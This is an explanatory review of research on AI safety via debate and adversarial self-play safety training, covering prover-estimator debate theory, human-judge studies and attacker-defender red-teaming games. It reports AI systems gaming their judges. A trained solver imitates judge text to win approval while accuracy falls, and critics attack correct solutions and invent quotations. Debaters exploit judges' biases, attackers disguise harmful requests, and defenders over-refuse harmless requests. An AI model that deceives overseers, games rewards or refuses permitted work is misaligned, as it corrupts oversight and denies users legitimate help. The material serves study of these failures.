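*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each debater is trained to maximize its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The debate is necessary only during training, and afterwards the model can answer without it.

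*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater, the coder, writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently from what the coder assumed. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

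If the code is wrong, the coder can defend it only by making a false claim. Each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can check that claim. A coder who expects this does better to write correct code. A reviewer who invents a fault loses in the same way. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

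A small calculation shows how much this asks of the opponent and the judge. Suppose the opponent attacks every answer and finds the flaw in a wrong one with probability s. The judge decides the final point correctly with probability j, and a wrong answer wins if nobody finds its flaw. A correct answer then wins with probability j and a wrong one with probability 1 − sj, so honesty pays only if

j > 1/(1 + s)

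The judge only has to be right more than half the time if the opponent always finds the flaw, but more than 91% of the time if the opponent finds one flaw in ten.

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, a judge with little computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so s is always 1.

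### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described how a dishonest debater can exploit debaters' limits by splitting a false claim into many parts, so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can tell which.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them if the number is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one range does, but has to guess which. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of having guessed right every time.

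One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail that a person can check any part. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the side arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But in the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every line works, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

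### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate but change what the second player does. The first player, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The second, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each part and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one part and bets that its probability is too high or too low. It splits that part further, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the new parts. If these imply that the earlier probability should move in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

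In the prime number example, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover can't identify the right range either. If it picks a range at random and bets that 10% is too high, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average gain of zero.

An estimator could use the same trick against a correct argument by doubting every part of it a little, so the protocol requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to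 10%.

Stability limits how much the estimator's errors can shrink as the argument splits into parts. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0.8, an error of 0.2. Either its probabilities for the parts don't support 0.8, and the prover wins the difference at once, or at least one part is off by 0.05 or more. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so an error of 0.05 in the next round counts as much as 0.2 in this one. In the final round, a human makes a judgement that the estimator can't influence.

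Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for arguments that split up to d times. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every part of it, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, except on a small share of questions. And for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

c/ρ^(d+1) + η

where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. Apart from this margin, a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 60% of what an honest one can secure. The second guarantee doesn't need stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, a correct prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

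With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256, and η has to be much smaller than that. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is about 6.6 million if η is a tenth of the payoff. It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, which is about a billion when q = 10.

The last theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a policy and the other (the follower) then chooses its best response. In the driving game, commitment solves the problem, because a driver who announces "left" can count on the other to choose left too. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, the order makes no difference, by von Neumann's theorem. But in prover-estimator debate, the prover has to commit first, because the proof builds the estimator by repeatedly consulting the prover's policy. The theorem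 states that in any approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that its ability to answer every part and the stability of its arguments each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy with the numbers above, each can fail on at most one question in 25,600.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a game in *When Debate Fails*, using Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long stories, and the estimator trained five times as often as the prover so that it could act as the follower. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely moved from its starting policy. Many of the parts the prover proposed had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives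 and gradient-based training, though they say that their results don't refute the theory. Small models and noisy rewards could explain the failure just as well, and because the prover hardly changed, the experiment doesn't show what behavior the incentives would produce.

### Does a debate help the judge?

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. When another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, removed this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

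*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) moved from prompting debaters to training them. An earlier AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so the study first trained a better-calibrated judge. It then used a version of DPO to train models to win debates over questions about short stories, which the judge could see only through quotations. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate was the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debater became stronger.

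*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts each chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three short turns.

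| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The human judges' gain from debate is statistically significant, but their accuracy started below 50%. Debate could have raised it to 50% just by confusing them into guessing, and they finished not far above that. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that difference was far from significant (p = 1.0). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant either.

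Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why results vary so much. On code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in two pairings of models, where the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was present. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

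*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether lies are harder to defend. It reports that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed, but sometimes wrote more elaborate, higher-quality arguments for the other side. A model's beliefs can also be false, so its advantage in defending them doesn't always favor the truth.

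Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one side of a debate used a cognitive bias to its advantage. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate chose that side in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the other judges, though the first group is tiny. Noticing a bias didn't seem to help, since judges who mentioned one chose that side about as often as judges who didn't.

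### Training against a critic

Debate was always meant as a training method, and the best evidence so far on that use comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. If the judge accepted the solution in a share r of its eight votes, the solver received r and the critic 1 − r. They measured true accuracy with an answer key, which they did not use in this training.

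Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, whose approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic, such as comments on the solution's quality. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. For a developer without an answer key, the stability is more valuable than the extra two points, because they couldn't tell when to stop the run without a critic.

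This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Even with limits, the critic learned to attack correct solutions, including when instructed to confirm them. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. A rebuttal by the solver helped in that setting, but not in Elasky and colleagues' tests, which involved no training.

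Dishonest critiques don't necessarily ruin the solver's training. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge. But if the critic wins every time, all solutions get zero reward and the solver learns nothing.

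Kenton and colleagues also compared solver and critic versions from slightly different points in training and saw no clear cycles. That test could miss a slow cycle like the one in the rock-paper-scissors run.

### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the opponent looks for requests that the model handles badly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model as both opponent and defender, a method called Self-RedTeam. They prove that at the equilibrium of a zero-sum version of the game, the defender answers every request in a way that the reward model rates as safe.

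The proof assumes that unsafe answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least zero. If the defender answered any request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time and push the defender's payoff below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies this theorem. If even one request has no answer that scores above zero, an attacker could send only that request and keep any defender from scoring above zero, so refusing everything is a minimax policy.

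Self-RedTeam therefore doesn't let the attacker choose what kind of request to send. Each round starts from a given request, half of them harmful and half harmless, and the attacker rewrites it while keeping its intent. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. If both amounts are 1, the payoffs are:

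| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers as asked | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attacker receives the negative of each number, so this part of the game is still zero-sum. Refusing everything no longer wins, but a useless reply to a harmless request earns as much as a good one. To keep answers useful, Liu and colleagues also train the model on ordinary helpful answers. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show the effect of each part:

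| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary answers | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary answers | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much safer than training on fixed attacks did. The ordinary answers kept it helpful but reduced the safety gain.

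*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) drops the zero-sum payoff for a different reason. Its judge prefers a helpful answer to a harmless request and a safe, related answer to a harmful one. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither kind of answer. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead wins when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless and helps with it, or treats a harmless request as harmful and deflects it, so gibberish earns neither player anything.

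AdvGame also trains two separate models, so it isn't self-play in the strict sense. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They compared the results for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Model and training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
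| Qwen, original | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame was the safest on this test and improved the Arena-Hard scores. But the Llama model refused three in ten harmless requests that looked suspicious, which is more than the "slightly decreased compliance" the paper describes. On a second test of harmless requests, its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The comparison with Self-RedTeam on Llama may be unfair, because Paulus and colleagues trained that version themselves. Liu and colleagues' own version answered 93.6% of the harmless requests.

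The new payoff explains only part of the improvement. One version of AdvGame kept a training method close to Self-RedTeam's and changed mainly the payoff and whether the players share one model. It gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the disguised requests on Qwen, about halfway between Self-RedTeam's 41.1% and the full method's 8.5%. Two technical choices in the full method mattered more than whether the attacker improved. The rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format, but it rose to 30.8% when separate scores replaced comparisons of two answers, and to 49.5% when the latest model generated the training examples instead of a running average of recent versions.

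Later methods differ in how they prevent needless refusals. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, reward the defender for safety on harmful requests and separately for helpfulness on harmless ones, which the attacker doesn't alter. They report safety competitive with earlier methods and little loss of general ability. *MAGIC* (2026) finds that a defender trained without an opponent refuses too much and that an improving attacker reduces this. Liu and colleagues' results slightly suggest the opposite, since their defender answered more harmless requests after training on fixed attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a strictly zero-sum payoff that scores a refusal or a safe redirection highest, so the payoff alone would not discourage a model from refusing everything.

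### Finding the flaw and judging it

Two debaters, or an attacker and a defender in a zero-sum game, have opposed roles, so they can't both gain from a private convention. Both designs still need an opponent that searches well.

In Paulus and colleagues' equilibrium analysis, the defender's best reply to a request doesn't depend on the attacker if the defender stores a separate probability for each answer. The attacker matters only because it determines which requests training covers, so a narrow attacker leaves gaps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker lost variety even though the defender kept changing, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't help.

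Debate also needs a way to find strong arguments. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) shows how low-regret learning can handle a game with too many possible arguments to list, given an "optimisation oracle", a procedure that finds a strong argument on request. A trained language model only approximates such an oracle.

After release, the defender is effectively a Stackelberg leader, because its policy is fixed and attackers can study it for as long as they like, as they did with KataGo. This matters because these defenders are far from exact minimax policies. One multi-turn attack still succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down from 76% before training. Three adaptive attacks on AdvGame's Qwen model succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time.

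The judge remains the other weak point, and results about how it should grade answers may not carry over from one task to another. Paulus and colleagues' defender was much safer when the judge compared two answers than when it scored them separately. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in maths without a critic, where comparing two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Their judge could at least have checked the arithmetic, but if a debate about personal advice comes down to how much honesty matters compared with kindness, there may be no final claim that a judge can check.
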